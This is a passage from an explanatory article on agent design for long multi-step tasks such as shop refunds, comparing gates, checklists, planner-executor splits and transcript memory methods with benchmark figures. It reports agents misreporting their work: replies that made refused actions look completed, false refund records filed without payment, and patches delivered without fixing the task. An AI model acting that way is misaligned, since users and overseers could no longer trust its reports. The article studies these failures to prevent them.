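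A gate works best when software can determine with certainty whether an action is allowed. On an airline customer-service benchmark, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to judge whether something in a text makes a task due, the same model scored 77% with the record in view and 70% to 72% with the gates. A strict gate lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63% to 55%. Of the roughly 22 choices it refused per run, 17 were correct.

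Where the information appears also matters. With the original request, Qwen3-235B repeated a finished step 21% of the time. An instruction not to redo the step reduced this to 1% when it came with the latest message, but only to 9% when it was in the system prompt. The checklist helped only when it came with the latest message.

An agent can also keep the record itself. In runs without reasoning, Qwen3-235B did better with its own unverified record (70% to 79% success) than with the accurate checklist (55% to 59%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state affects behaviour more than reading it. The agent still wrongly repeated a step 21 to 27 times in every 128 runs, so software should check the agent's record.

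Showing the full checklist with every message increased token use by 34% to 58%. The designs with instructions or a gate used no more tokens than the transcript alone, even counting the extra calls that match requests to steps, because the agents gave shorter replies. A gate can mislead users, though. In one set of runs, the agent's replies made 70 of 86 refused actions look completed. Telling the agent about the refusal before it replied solved this.

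### Separate stages and separate agents

The execute-summarize design splits the work by deliverable, which addresses both of FlowBench's main failures. Many other systems split it by role, with one agent planning and another acting. This doesn't solve the same problem, because if the planner leaves the refund record out of its plan, the acting agent gets no instruction to file it.

Splitting work by role can also slow it down and lower its quality. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, compared a single GPT-4o agent, a planner and executor that shared a memory, and a system with a separate planner, executor and memory. All three designs completed all 15 tasks per configuration, so the experiment can't show whether splitting prevents omissions. The single agent scored higher than the three-part system on all five measures of quality, including 8.1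 against 7.1 out of 10 for filling in tool arguments.

| Design | Time with 6 distractors | Time with 25 distractors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71 s | 231 s | 3.2 times |
| Planner and executor, shared memory | 108 s | 244 s | 2.3 times |
| Planner, executor and separate memory | 189 s | 260 s | 1.4 times |

Sompalle concludes that separation works best when there are many distractors, because the three-part system slowed down least as their number grew. But with 25 distractors it was still the slowest design, and the single agent was the fastest. The three-part system might overtake the single agent with even more distractors. Sompalle advises against the middle design, which was slower than the single agent and did not come first on any measure of quality.

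Information can also be lost when a planner hands over to an actor. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each fill in the same form about what it saw in puzzle games. The two contradicted each other at least once in 85% of the failed runs the researchers analysed. The contradictions didn't necessarily cause the failures. Even with Claude Opus 5 in both roles, the two disagreed at 26.5% of handovers, and at that rate 84% of runs with six independent handovers would contain a disagreement, whether they failed or not.

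Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Li and colleagues gave actors sub-goals that were impossible to carry out. GPT-5.6 Sol returned these sub-goals to the planner 0.4% of the time without the relevant facts and 94.5% of the time with them. Similarly, an agent told to "refund the card" may not ask for a new plan unless it knows that the card has expired.

A remedy called ConPAct pauses the game when the two forms conflict and shows both agents the disputed facts. The agents discuss them and can revise the plan or the action. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as actor, success on MiniGrid puzzles rose from 38.6% to 54.4%. On another puzzle game, the agents resolved 98.0% of disagreements when both took part, but only 37.7% when the actor alone could make corrections. On ordinary desktop tasks, ConPAct raised success by at most one percentage point over the better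 of a single ReAct agent and the usual planner-actor pair, so the large gain may be specific to puzzles.

Errors made before a handover can also spread. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs, 59 of them from a system in which a manager assembles a team of agents. In ten of those 59, the manager gave the team a garbled or different task, so the agents that did the work never saw the real question. Something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error.

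A language model annotated the 95 runs and judged that returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56 others, it found the fault in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it. Nobody tested the remedies. Still, given the ten garbled handovers, passing on the user's original instruction word for word along with the planner's version seems a simple precaution.

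### Trimming the transcript

The earlier experiments on deleting reasoning and tool output found little benefit and some harm, although trimming is supposed to help when irrelevant text distracts an agent from its instructions. An agent also relies on the transcript to know what it has already done. When Zhang and colleagues erased the reply in which Qwen3-235B had completed a step, the agent repeated that step 79% of the time, up from 21%.

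The researchers also tried replacing most of the transcript with retrieved memories. The agent saw the plan, the last two exchanges and the earlier passages most relevant to the new message. It completed at most 2% of runs without an error, and omissions were the most common problem. When the researchers added the same kind of passages to the full transcript, the success rate was 67% to 71%, so the memories were useful alongside the transcript but could not replace it.

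A more selective approach organises old information around the agent's instructions. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, by Wang, Peng and Wang (2026), describes ACG, a system that stores every result with its source and, where it can, links it to the exact words of the instruction it serves. Before each step, ACG gives the model the recent history and up to 5,000 tokens of older evidence, grouped by requirement. Anything left out stays in storage for later steps.

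The table compares ACG with ReAct and with ACON, a method that compresses the history. The figures are success rates.

| Benchmark | Model | ReAct | ACG | ACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and travel planning | GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.8% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.4% | 11.7% | 3.1% |
| Finding information | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.4% | 73.5% | 10.2% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.2% | 62.7% | 48.4% |
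| Fixing software | GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.3% | 64.7% | 50.0% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.7% | 63.3% | 31.3% |

ACG beat ReAct in five of the six comparisons, though some of the gains were small. ACON did worse than ReAct in all six. The researchers ran these methods in their own setup, and another system they tested completed no planning tasks. Poor adaptation to that setup may explain some of the low scores, so the results are only weak evidence against compression.

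The software tasks also show that an agent can deliver a patch without solving the task. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 26.2% of ReAct's failed runs ended without a patch, compared with 0.9% of ACG's. On 300 tasks, missing patches therefore fell from about 34 to one, but successes rose by only 20, so many of the extra patches were presumably wrong.

ACG can require many more model calls than ReAct. On the software tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna typically made 29 calls with ACG and 15 with ReAct. A shop that has to summarise its transcripts could start with a method that needs fewer calls, such as leaving the original instruction and the payment confirmations out of the summary and sending them to the model unchanged.

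### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the refund agent has handled 1,000 orders and failed on 200. The shop sorts each failure by its earliest cause, as Wang and colleagues did with the multi-agent runs, because looking only at the final mistake can be misleading. In 37 of the 88 runs that Wang and colleagues could compare with human labels, the error began before the step that people had marked as decisive.

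The shop then tests what the agent can do when each remedy works perfectly:

- Given the log of a completed refund, it files a good record 90% of the time.
- Asked only to pay a refund it had skipped, it succeeds 80% of the time.
- Told that a card has expired and that another payment method exists, it pays the refund 70% of the time.
- With the store-credit tool hidden, it pays the refund correctly in 80% of the cases where it had issued credit.

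A remedy can recover at most the number of failures multiplied by the agent's success rate on its remaining work.

| Failure | Runs | Remedy | Calculation | Most it could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing, instruction still in the last input | 70 | Check before stopping | 70 × 0.9 | 63 |
| Record missing, instruction lost in a summary | 20 | Keep the instruction out of the summary | 20 × 0.9 | 18 |
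| Record filed, refund never attempted | 40 | Separate stages | 40 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 29 |
| Agent kept trying an expired card | 30 | Reminder after a repeated error | 30 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 19 |
| Store credit issued instead of a refund | 15 | Hide the store-credit tool | 15 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 11 |
| Refund paid, record inaccurate | 15 | Better model or record form | Not estimated | 0 from these remedies |
| Payment held because the manager was away | 10 | Clearer approval rule | Not estimated | 0 from these remedies |
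| Total | 200 | | | 140 |

The total of 140 is an upper limit. It assumes that every reminder arrives in time, that no summary drops anything else the agent needs, and that the agent's chance of filing a good record doesn't depend on how hard the refund was. It also assumes that the shop can cancel any store credit before paying the refund.

The remedies overlap, so the shop may not need all of them. A check for both confirmations would also catch the 20 runs in which a summary dropped the instruction and the 40 in which the agent never attempted the refund. But in those 40 runs, the agent would already have filed a false record. Separate stages prevent this if the software withholds the record tool until it has confirmed the payment.

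The ten held payments are different because the agent was right to wait for approval. For these, the check should accept a report that the manager is away, since requiring a payment confirmation would push the agent to break the approval rule.

Having a model check every run could also spoil some of the 800 orders that went well. If its messages did so at the rate seen in the security experiment, 3 in 51, the shop would lose about 47 of them. A software check for a payment confirmation and a filed record would not interfere with complete runs, so the shop should probably try that first.
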